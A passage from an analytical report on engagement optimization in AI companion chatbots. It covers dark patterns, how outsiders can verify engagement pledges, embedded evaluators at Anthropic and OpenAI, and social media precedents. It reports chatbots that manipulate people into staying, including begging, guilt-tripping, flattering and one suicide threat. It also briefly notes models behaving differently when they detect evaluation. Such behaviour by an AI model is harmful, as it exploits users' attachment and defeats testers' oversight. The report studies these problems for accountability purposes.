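The company said the service would continue and users' data would pass to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. This gives the limit on minors some protection, because a new owner who wanted teenagers back would have to recruit them again without their old accounts or data. The attorneys general who had told the court that any sale must address child safety and age checks would also be watching.

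A company's product policy does not automatically bind whoever buys its assets. Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids passing on personal data can sell that data only in keeping with the policy, or with a judge's approval after the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. The law has no similar rule for promises about design. Unless the sale contract or the court's order includes the design limit, the new owner can drop it and is then bound only by laws that apply to every owner.

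The new owner will also have to cut costs or earn more from each user quickly, because the $32 million price equals about four months of Character.AI's losses at their August rate. A promise that depends on a founder's convictions or a company's concern for its reputation is least reliable under this kind of pressure. Promises about engagement are likely to face such pressure again, because many companion apps are small and some will fail.

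### Gains now and losses later

The long-run profit from engagement optimization depends on how many customers it drives away. If replies that plead with users to stay raised a companion app's monthly loss of subscribers from 10% to 12%, the average subscription would fall from ten months to 8.3, and the app would need to earn 20% more per subscriber each month to compensate. An extra half-minute of chat after each goodbye would be very unlikely to bring in that much. A hint that annoys nobody wouldn't cause these losses, so even a small gain from it would be worthwhile.

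Companion firms therefore have a selfish reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but not the subtler ones. The cost of computing has been their main natural restraint, but it is falling. Google cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, according to Business Chief. At that rate, extra conversation that cost a firm $2 per subscriber a month at the start of the year would have cost 44 cents by the end, so a clingy personality that had been too expensive to run would have become profitable.

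Firms that sell assistants have more to lose from manipulation, because customers who want work done can compare products. The HH episode partly supports this. Two days of complaints about flattery that users noticed and found ridiculous outweighed a successful A/B test, which had measured whether people returned the next day but not whether the product would embarrass them. But the same customers put up with GG's milder flattery for months. Many of them liked it, and some protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

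The loss from holding back also depends on who the rivals are. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the operating income of Google's parent company at $40.6 billion for one quarter, more than OpenAI expects to take in during all of 2026. Google could afford to run Gemini at a loss for years, with or without limits on engagement. OpenAI depends on investors who expect growth, so even a temporary fall in daily users can be costly. That may be why a safer model that most users kept using still led to a Code Orange within three months.

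## Whether outsiders can check that a limit is kept

A firm under the pressure that OpenAI felt in October 2025 could quietly drop a limit on engagement optimization. Whether outsiders would notice depends on what the limit covers. Anyone can see a streak by opening the app, but it takes many conversations to find out whether a chatbot flatters people or pleads with them to stay. Session lengths and late-night use appear mainly in the firm's records. Only the firm's staff know which measures it used to train a model or to choose the version it released.

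Unfortunately, the limits that are easiest to check are also the easiest to satisfy without changing much.

### Features anyone can see

Users, journalists, app stores and regulators can all check a promise about notifications, streaks or rewards, because they need only a phone and some time. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, did this systematically for five popular apps that simulate relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In each app, a researcher followed a script on a newly reset phone, creating an account and a character, exploring the menus, buying a subscription and going through the steps to cancel it. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send. Two people then independently reviewed most of the recordings.

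They recorded 276 dark patterns, meaning interface designs that benefit the firm at the user's expense. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for their first visit of the day, and Linky and Paradot also did so for turning on notifications. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever a user closed a chat.

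Outsiders can see a feature more easily than they can agree that it is manipulative. The reviewers disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, often because they could not agree on when an ordinary sales or engagement technique becomes harmful. They disagreed most often about designs that did not fit an established category, such as rewards for inviting friends. A promise to avoid "manipulative features" would lead to the same disagreements, so a firm that wants people to be able to check whether it keeps its promise should name the features it is giving up.

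A firm that promises not to use a particular feature can replace it with something similar. If it promised not to use streaks, it could introduce a "relationship level" that rises with daily visits. Linky, Paradot and Replika already have levels, some of which unlock greater intimacy with the character.

A firm could also shift the pressure to stay from the app's menus to the chatbot's messages. Nomi had no games, levels or shops, but when Rauh and colleagues said they were going to delete the app, its character begged them not to go and said it would miss them. HiWaifu's character made a mildly guilt-inducing remark and walked away. Nomi's reply shows that an app can press people to stay without any of the features a promise would probably name. The researchers sent only one such message to each app, so the replies don't show that Nomi is usually clingier than HiWaifu.

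### What the chatbot writes

Researchers with ordinary accounts can test a chatbot's replies, but they may miss behaviour that appears only after months of use. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, instead interviewed 16 people whose romantic relationships with chatbots had begun when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Most had used companion apps, but some had formed these relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

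Some users' chatbots kept asking follow-up questions, demanded reassurance and sometimes became jealous. One woman had decided to delete Replika, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When another tried to leave a Character.AI companion, it threatened to kill itself. A third described a companion on an app called BIMOBIMO that blocked her whenever they argued. Winning it back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

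Sixteen interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. Some participants had already written publicly about their relationships, and they chose which excerpts to share. The interviews also can't show why a model wrote a particular reply. A user created the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. If Character.AI promised that its own characters would never threaten users, it could keep the promise and still host this one.

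The interviews suggest that tests on new accounts may make a chatbot look better than it is. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers a psychological reason. When a companion acts hurt by a goodbye, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. De Freitas predicts that such pleas will keep people in the conversation longer if they are already attached to the chatbot. If he is right, experiments with new users understate the effect on regular users.

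Testers also need to run many conversations. If a chatbot pleads in response to 1% of farewells, a tester who says goodbye 200 times has an 87% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). But if it pleads only with people who have used it for six months, testers with new accounts won't see it however many times they say goodbye.

De Freitas suggests that auditors ask whether a feature supports the user or makes it harder to leave. This test works well for goodbyes, because a tester can see whether the chatbot lets the user go. It works less well for follow-up questions, because a good tutor asks them too. A firm could also keep a promise not to plead with departing users while still hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to tell them, which held people longest in the experiments on farewells.

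Outsiders could also use a benchmark, a standard set of test prompts with a scoring method. Rauh and colleagues cite DarkBench, which tests for dark patterns in language models' text. It came out in 2025, so its original scores describe models that firms have since replaced. To hold a firm to a promise, researchers would need scores for current models, from long conversations as well as short ones.

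Even with a current benchmark, a firm could train its model to do well on the published prompts and change nothing else. The model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organization's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior. Testers could reduce both problems by keeping some prompts secret and writing them to look like ordinary conversations.

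### How much people use it

A firm knows exactly how long people use its chatbot. Outsiders can make rough estimates from surveys or from screen-time records that people volunteer, and a regulator may be able to demand the firm's own figures. Even accurate figures can mislead, because a firm can choose which ones to limit. It could cap sessions at an hour but let people start another immediately, or promise to reduce late-night use and then make up the lost time with morning notifications.

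Suppose a chatbot has 100 million daily users who each spend 20 minutes on it, for a total of 2 billion minutes a day. If the number of daily users rises by 5% and each still spends 20 minutes, total use rises by 100 million minutes a day. The firm could still truthfully report that its average daily user spends no longer in the app than before.

The effect on individuals depends on where the extra daily users came from. Suppose the original 100 million daily users came from a group of 200 million people who each open the app every other day, and so spend an average of 70 minutes a week on it. The firm could gain 5 million daily users by attracting 10 million new people with the same habits, or by getting the existing 200 million to open the app slightly more often.

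| | Daily users | Minutes per daily user | Total minutes a day | Weekly minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 million | 70 |
| New people join | 105 million | 20 | 2,100 million | 70 |
| The same people return more often | 105 million | 20 | 2,100 million | 73.5 |
| The same people return for extra five-minute visits | 105 million | 19.3 | 2,025 million | 70.9 |

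In the last row, everyone spends more time with the chatbot, yet the average time per daily user falls. A firm could present that fall as evidence that it was helping people spend less time in the app.

Read literally, OpenAI's pledge not to optimize for time spent doesn't cover daily users, so a 5% rise in daily users wouldn't breach it. But ordinary users would probably take the pledge to mean that OpenAI isn't trying to make them use ChatGPT more. On that reading, the rise would be a breach if OpenAI achieved it by deliberately bringing the same people back more often, but not if it attracted new people with a better product.

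A regulator can't tell from the usage figures alone whether the firm kept its limit, because the third row of the table could also describe an honest improvement. A regulator who suspected a breach would need to know why the firm released that version.

The outcomes people worry about most, such as emotional dependence, are even harder to check. Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* points out that there is no agreed way to measure dependence across a large population, and that companies report on their own safety. Fathom promotes independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government would license to test products. The government would set a goal, such as no measurable rise in users' dependence over time, and these bodies would work out how to test for it.

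That might produce better measures, but if several bodies offered different tests, a firm could choose the most lenient one. A reader who commented on Fathom's essay drew a different lesson from economics, which is to monitor conduct when outcomes are hard to measure. For chatbot firms, that means looking at how they make decisions.

### What outside assessors can see

The public has mostly learned about such decisions late, from employees who talk to reporters or from documents that courts release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies, which could in principle reveal problems much sooner.

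Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR is to examine material that Anthropic can't make public, then publish its conclusions and as much of the evidence as it can. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reported that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

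The first report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

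A report on engagement would probably have similar redactions, since firms regard training methods and A/B test results as trade secrets. Readers would then have to take the assessor's word for much of it. That may be acceptable, because investors rely on auditors without seeing a company's invoices. But it works only if the assessor answers a precise question and the firm can't edit the answer.

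OpenAI's programme gives assessors less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's pledge on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers.

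Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted). They can examine a handful of models, many transcripts from training and testing, and the private reasoning that models write before they answer. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

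OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

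Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align or control them, including whether training encourages this. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI describes the programme as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and neither Transluce nor Apollo lists engagement among its subjects. The closest topic is Transluce's work on manipulation, which might uncover a model that pressures people to stay. Earlier outside testing had similar priorities. For GPT-5, the model whose cooler tone helped set off the Code Orange, OpenAI lists outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, but no test of whether the model kept people talking. METR's first report from inside Anthropic wasn't about engagement either.

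To cover engagement, these programmes would have to give assessors access to company records as well as models. An assessor who tried OpenAI's HH model in April 2025 could have found that it flattered people, as OpenAI's own staff did. But the assessor would have needed the A/B test results to learn that HH had also done well at bringing people back, and managers' messages about the release to find out whether those results decided it.

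The rules on publication might also have to change. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early could help attackers. But if a firm breaks a promise, stopping once an assessor notices doesn't undo the breach, so the assessor should still report that it happened and how long it lasted.

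### Separating the people who count visits

Assessors can inspect only the records a firm keeps, and they will find little if the same managers set engagement targets and choose the models. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) proposes changing how firms make these decisions. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over another person's interests and a duty to use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that AI developers can become fiduciaries when they design an assistant to appear to act for the user, people come to rely on it over time, and the developers keep control over how it behaves.

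A fiduciary owes a duty of loyalty. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she partly owns has broken this duty even if the client profits, because her own interest influenced the decision. Lange applies the same reasoning to a developer that lets its interest in engagement shape the model at users' expense. Nobody would have to show that a particular user was harmed. This would make enforcement much easier, because harm from chatbots is hard to prove and may take months to appear.

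Lange distinguishes between the signals a firm might train on. Signals that track whether the user benefited create no conflict between the firm's interest and the user's. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence. It becomes disloyal if the firm knows that flattery earns higher ratings and doesn't correct for this because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue put the two interests directly in conflict.

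To deal with that conflict, Lange proposes that firms separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training, choose tests or decide when the model should intervene. Independent reviewers would check training and evaluation against users' interests, and the firm would have to justify in writing any choice that put engagement first. It would also record the reasons for each decision that affects users and make specific people responsible for it. If these measures can't keep the firm's interest in engagement from influencing its judgment, Lange thinks the firm must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

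These measures would give an assessor something to inspect, but a firm could adopt them in name only. Two separate teams might report to the same executive, who sees both sets of figures and has a target for daily users. Staff could decide on a release for other reasons and write the official ones afterwards. Lange acknowledges that firms might claim compliance while leaving the conflict intact, and that separation is harder here than in finance. An adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, but a developer may train a model partly to raise an engagement measure.

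His proposal would also restrict some changes that reduce engagement. Suppose a firm announces in advance that it will make its assistant disagree with people more often, and expects to lose some usage. Lange argues that the firm may still breach a duty of good faith if it imposes its own view of what is good for users on people who had relied on the earlier version. He would require the firm to justify such a change more fully and, where possible, let users choose. That seems fair to someone who has built a working routine around an assistant, but it is riskier for someone who relies on a chatbot's flattery and may well choose to keep it.

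Lange offers these duties as standards for how a firm should organize itself, not as rights that users can already enforce in court. A firm could turn the most useful parts into a public promise.

### A pledge that someone could catch a firm breaking

Such a promise might read:

> We will not use time spent, messages sent or how often people return to train our chatbot, or to choose between versions or features of it. We also will not use any score built to predict these figures. The people who make these choices will not see the figures until they have decided. For five years, we will keep a record of each choice and of every measure those people saw. An independent assessor will have access to these records and to our staff, and will publish each year whether we kept this promise. We will not edit that conclusion. We will pay a fixed penalty for each breach, and give users a year's notice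 before changing any of these terms.

Under this wording, an assessor wouldn't have to work out anyone's motives. If return rates appeared in the results managers compared before a release, the firm would have broken its promise, even if everyone involved said they cared only about quality. OpenAI's choice of HH would have broken such a promise if the managers who approved it had seen how often its testers came back.

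The firm could still train on thumbs-up ratings, which may reward flattery, so it would need a separate promise to test for flattery. Managers could also share figures in conversation without recording them. An assessor would be more likely to discover this by interviewing staff, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors already include discussions with employees.

The pledge would also deprive the firm of useful information before a release, because a fall in return visits can be an early sign that a new version is worse. Managers would have to rely on other evidence, such as error rates, complaints and tests of whether people finished what they came to do. The firm could still look at return visits after the release to find faults, as long as it didn't use them to choose the next version.

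The penalty for a breach would have to be large. Suppose a year-long breach raised use by 5% and so earned OpenAI an extra $150 million from advertising. If the assessor had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million to make the breach unprofitable on average.

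## Whether social media companies kept their voluntary limits

Social media companies have made promises about engagement since at least 2018, none of which carried a fixed penalty for a breach. Leaks and lawsuits have since exposed the kind of internal records an assessor would want. Most of these records concern teenagers, but they show how companies act when a limit starts to reduce use of their products.

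### Facebook replaces one measure with another

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. No one outside the company was responsible for checking whether Facebook followed through.

Facebook had already accepted a drop in use by then. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, the company, now called Meta, said it had "reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours every day". WGBH (2018) reported that the drop came from changes made before the January announcement, such as showing fewer viral videos. It was about 5% of all time on the site, or two minutes a day for each of 1.4 billion daily users.

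The company could afford for users to spend less time on its platform. Its advertising revenue grew by nearly 50% in 2017, and Quartz reported that rising advertisement prices should make up for any lost income. Computerworld noted one worrying sign, a drop in daily users in the United States and Canada from 185 million to 184 million in a quarter.

After January, Facebook ranked posts largely by "meaningful social interactions", a score that still measured engagement, giving points for comments, reactions and shares. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee, in which Facebook's researchers warned that the score favoured posts that made people angry, because angry arguments produce many comments. In 2020 staff had proposed weakening part of the formula. Facebook did so for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal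 account Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if that would materially lower the score.

*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report on documents from American lawsuits, quotes an internal complaint about the same formula. Facebook counted an angry-face reaction as four times as important as a "like", even though Zuckerberg had suggested using it to show dislike of a post. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face to zero, and the Washington Post reported that people used the site as much as before. But the company held back from another correction that looked likely to reduce use.

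Facebook didn't break its word, because it had never promised to ignore comments. Similarly, OpenAI's pledge on time spent doesn't cover return visits.

### TikTok's one-hour limit

TikTok announced in March 2023 that users under 18 would have a default daily limit of 60 minutes. After an hour, teenagers see a prompt and can enter a passcode to keep watching, so the limit is in effect a reminder. TikTok alone decided how to judge whether the limit worked.

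In October 2024, the Kentucky attorney general's office accidentally filed an unredacted complaint against TikTok that revealed how the company judged its screen-time tool. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that less screen time was not among the measures of success, and that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. In TikTok's experiment, their use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Kentucky alleges that TikTok then made no attempt to improve the tool.

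Other filings suggest a stricter limit on how much use TikTok was willing to lose. Chapman and Steinberg cite an executive who would accept a 5% drop in use among minors and excessive users, and a product manager who said that leadership wanted staff to track the tools against that figure. An employee noted that these users see advertisements, so a larger drop could reduce revenue. For a teenager at the 90th percentile, who spends 242 minutes a day on the app, a 5% drop is about 12 minutes a day.

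Companies often set limits like this in A/B tests because if a new button makes usage collapse, something has probably gone wrong. But a tool meant to reduce usage succeeds when usage falls, so a limit on the drop restricts how effective the tool is allowed to be.

TikTok disputes Kentucky's account. A spokesperson quoted by KEYT called many of the claims "inaccurate and misleading" and pointed to safety features the company had launched voluntarily. In the lawsuits, an expert for the plaintiffs also cites A/B tests with results more favorable to TikTok than the experiment in Kentucky's complaint. In those tests, TikTok's time-management tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. The tests may have covered different tools or heavier users than Kentucky's experiment. Even a 15-minute reduction would leave the average teenager in that experiment well above an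 hour a day.

### Instagram's reminders and Teen Accounts

Instagram, which Meta also owns, launched an opt-in reminder called Take a Break in December 2021. Before the launch, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn it on and that it wouldn't affect time spent or revenue. Chapman and Steinberg report that 0.4% of teenagers used it.

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, later testified that the team had asked to turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers. Management refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he told the court, referring to Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected in the same trial that the lawyers were dwelling on one feature out of many (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety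 feature*).

The team was right about defaults. The figures below come from Chapman and Steinberg, except the Snapchat figure, which comes from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *New KGI Report Finds US Litigation Reveals Gaps*.

| Tool | Starting position | Who had it on |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily limit reminder | On | 77–91% of users |
| TikTok sleep reminder | Off | 0.7–1.8% of users |
| TikTok screen-time break | Off | About 1.5% of users |
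| Instagram Take a Break | Off | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Snapchat parental tools | Off | 0.33% of teenagers |
| Facebook parental supervision | Off | 0.15% of minors |

Turning on a time reminder by default isn't enough to reduce use. Most TikTok users have the daily reminder switched on, but anyone can dismiss it in seconds, and it did little to cut the time teenagers spend on the app.

In September 2024, Meta began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts. These show a reminder after 60 minutes and mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to change the settings. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes tests by the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee. They posed as teenagers, parents and strangers, kept the default settings, and tried 47 of the 53 safety tools listed on Meta's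 website. They rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available, 9 as useful but limited, and 8 as working as advertised.

Seven of the tools concerned time and compulsive use, and five of those failed. The test accounts never received the promised late-night prompts to close the app. A teenager who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to go through 50 switches on ten screens. The testers also could not find Take a Break, which Ortutay says Meta made the default for teenagers in 2024. Meta may have replaced it with the 60-minute reminder. Quiet Mode, which mutes notifications overnight, worked.

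Fairplay campaigns for regulation, and a prompt that doesn't appear on a few test accounts may still appear on others. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers in the new accounts were spending less time on Instagram at night. Night use could have fallen even if the report was right, because Quiet Mode covers those hours, but Meta didn't say in its statement how large the drop was.

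A wider audit in 2026 suggests the problem isn't limited to Instagram. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* says that 51 of 86 features tested on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were broken, hard to find or missing. The 51 include features that work but that a child couldn't realistically find and use, as the team explained on a Social Science Research Council site. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* reports that the companies largely disputed the results.

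Meta accepted stricter limits in August 2026 as part of a $17 billion settlement with 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). If the court approves, under-18s will be limited to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined unless a parent allows more. KTVU's *See list* reports that if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube take similar steps, the cap will fall to one hour and last ten years instead of five. According to EPIC, a privacy group, roughly 30% of the money also depends on TikTok and YouTube matching the restrictions and making their own payments. Meta argued that teenagers who meet a limit on one app "simply move to another". This is the argument for collective restraint, but Meta made it only when settling a lawsuit.

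### What internal documents can prove

Zuckerberg once told Congress that he did not give Instagram's team goals for increasing the time people spend. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer confronted him with a 2022 document that listed "milestones" for raising average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that the company used to have such goals but had replaced them with goals for "utility and value", and that time was only a proxy for whether people found Instagram valuable (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, 2026). In another document, quoted in KQ2, Mosseri wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

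This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle whether Zuckerberg's statement was false, because a projection isn't an instruction and a team doesn't necessarily adopt one executive's ambition as its target. Still, staff who know that management expects 46 minutes have a reason to prefer the version of the app that reaches that figure.

TikTok's 5% ceiling is much stronger evidence than stray remarks in chat messages because it was a rule that staff applied to real decisions. Volichenko's testimony is also strong because he described a specific proposal and why it failed. But plaintiffs choose which passages to put in their filings, many of the documents have no date, and Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that the companies haven't yet had a full opportunity to present other evidence.

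The documents also become public late. The public learned about TikTok's measures of success 19 months after the company announced its limit. The Haugen documents appeared 44 months after Facebook's feed change, and Meta's forecast for Take a Break came out almost four years after the launch. In the earlier example of firms X and Y, even very patient firms could sustain an agreement only if a breach was discovered within 40 months. Managers at chatbot firms may also write less down now that lawyers have read these messages aloud in court.

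### The European code on disinformation

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation concerns false content and sets no limit on engagement. It is still a useful comparison because it covered several of the same companies, asked them to report on changes that might cost them money, and began as a voluntary scheme before the EU linked it to a law.

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were the first technology companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, in 2018. They reported on their own progress, and a 2020 European Commission review criticized the code's lack of common measures and independent oversight. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Each signatory could choose which commitments to accept, and the code carried no fines. The largest platforms had to report every six months.

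Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In February 2023 the European Commission publicly complained that Twitter's report contained too little data, and in May the company left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. The only penalty available was public embarrassment, which evidently didn't deter Musk.

The Commission then tied the code to the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Since July 2025, a platform can cite the code as evidence that it is dealing with disinformation, and independent auditors check whether it has kept the commitments it signed. A breach of the code still brings no automatic fine, but it may help the Commission show that a platform has broken the Act.

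Before the change took effect, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Saying so openly was better than signing a promise it didn't intend to keep. But the withdrawal suggests that a company may accept a broad promise while nobody is auditing it, then narrow the promise before audits begin. A chatbot firm could do the same with a pledge on engagement.

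Twitter, now called X, was still bound by the Act after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data, two subjects the code had also covered.

But a duty to report doesn't guarantee a useful report. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta's and TikTok's risk assessments under the Act mostly list safety tools without showing whether they work. TikTok disclosed that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords, but gave readers no way to tell whether that number was good or bad. Both companies had far better measurements in their own files. A chatbot firm could satisfy a vague reporting rule just as easily by counting the break reminders it had shown.

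### Ratings from outside

The Mental Health Coalition (2026), a nonprofit, launched Safe Online Standards in February, a newer voluntary scheme meant to give parents something simpler to read. Companies submit documents about their policies and features, and an expert panel gives each platform a colour-coded rating. Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, agreed to take part.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the organizers developed the online safety ratings system without money from the technology industry and compare it to Hollywood's age ratings. Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system* adds that the coalition has worked extensively with Meta in the past. The coalition does not appear to have published any ratings yet, so it is not known whether a bad rating would change a company's behaviour.

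Unlike Hollywood's film raters, who watch the film, a panel that mainly reads what companies submit could easily credit Take a Break as a safeguard without learning that almost nobody used it. The panel might not learn whether YouTube's break and bedtime reminders work either. YouTube staff admitted in 2025 that they "don't know if" the reminders "work", because they hadn't looked into it closely. The ratings would mean more if the panel ran tests like Fairplay's and refused to credit any tool whose effect the company wouldn't disclose.

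### The limits that lasted

Facebook's earlier restraint depended on market conditions that didn't last. It could give up 50 million hours of use a day in 2017, when advertisement prices were rising and it had no strong rival in short videos. After TikTok became a strong rival, Meta filled Instagram and Facebook with its own short videos, called Reels. Mosseri wrote that Reels had "driven time to all-time highs" on Instagram.

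Quiet Mode is a more encouraging case, because it was still working when Fairplay's testers tried it, even though it probably does reduce Instagram use. According to an internal presentation that Chapman and Steinberg cite, notifications set off a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. Quiet Mode is on by default, younger teenagers can't remove it alone, and a parent can tell at once if a phone keeps buzzing at night. Meta also introduced it for all teenagers when dozens of states were already suing and Congress was considering a children's safety bill.

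Meta also had little advertising money at stake. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of its advertising revenue. That figure understates their value, since an internal document describes people who join Facebook at around 10 to 12 as the users who stay longest. But Meta would presumably resist a break reminder for adults more strongly than it resisted the one for teenagers, because adults bring in nearly all the revenue.

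### How chatbots differ

Chatbots lack most of the network effects that keep people on social media because their friends are there, so customers can more easily punish a firm for breaking a promise by leaving. Customers can also leave more easily if keeping the promise makes the product less pleasant, as OpenAI feared they would after GPT-5. Meta could let use fall by two minutes per person with little risk that people would move to another service.

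Chatbot firms also earn more of their income from subscriptions than social media companies do. TikTok loses advertising income when a teenager watches for 12 minutes less, but a chatbot subscriber who spends less time still pays the same flat fee. A chatbot firm should therefore find a limit on minutes easier to keep than TikTok did, at least until advertising becomes a large part of its income. A limit on return visits could still reduce renewals.

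The third difference is that a chatbot talks to the user. A TikTok video can't respond to the pop-up that interrupts it, but a chatbot can follow a break reminder with an interesting question. A firm could therefore leave every reminder switched on and still choose a model that draws people straight back into conversation. Testers would have to check both whether the reminder appears and what the chatbot writes after it.

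A chatbot could also be better than a pop-up at getting people to take a break. TikTok found that 91% of users watched its break videos for less than five seconds, but people might pay more attention if the chatbot itself suggested stopping for the night and then let the conversation end. OpenAI could easily measure the effect of ChatGPT's existing break reminders, but it does not appear to have published how many people stop when they see one or how soon they return.

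## When industry bodies have held their members to a rule

Social media companies mostly wrote their own limits and judged whether they had kept them. An industry can instead set up or fund a self-regulatory body to write rules for its members and check that they follow them. Such a body can hold several rivals to the same limit. Each firm then has less reason to fear that restraint will send its customers elsewhere, as long as most of its rivals join and the body can punish members that break the rules.

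In *Self-Regulation and the Media*, Campbell (1999) reviewed attempts at self-regulation in broadcasting, children's advertising, films, comic books and video games. She concluded that self-regulation rarely achieves what its supporters claim, though it has sometimes usefully supplemented government regulation. She thinks success may depend on the industry's incentives and structure, the government's ability to regulate, whether the standard is measurable, and whether the public takes part.

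Four American schemes differ on most of these points.

| Scheme | Rule | Who checked | Penalty | Outside threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game ratings | No sale of Mature games to unaccompanied under-17s | Undercover shoppers | Bad publicity for the shop | Congress, state laws | Teenagers' success rate fell from 84% to 13% |
| Responsible Care, before certification | Follow codes on pollution and safety | Mostly the members themselves | Almost none | Public distrust after a disaster | Members improved more slowly than the industry |
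| Food advertising pledge | Advertise only foods that meet nutrition standards to under-12s | The body that runs the pledge | Expulsion, referral to regulators | Concern about childhood obesity | High compliance, by the scheme's own reports |
| Television code | Limits on advertising minutes per hour | Random checks of stations' logs | Loss of a seal | The broadcasting regulator | Regulator judged it effective; an antitrust case ended it |

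### Shops that turned teenagers away

The American video game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after senators threatened to regulate violent games. The board gives each game an age rating, and M, for Mature, means 17 and over. The board doesn't sell games, so it depends on stores to refuse sales to children. Large retailers adopted policies against selling M-rated games to children who came in without a parent.

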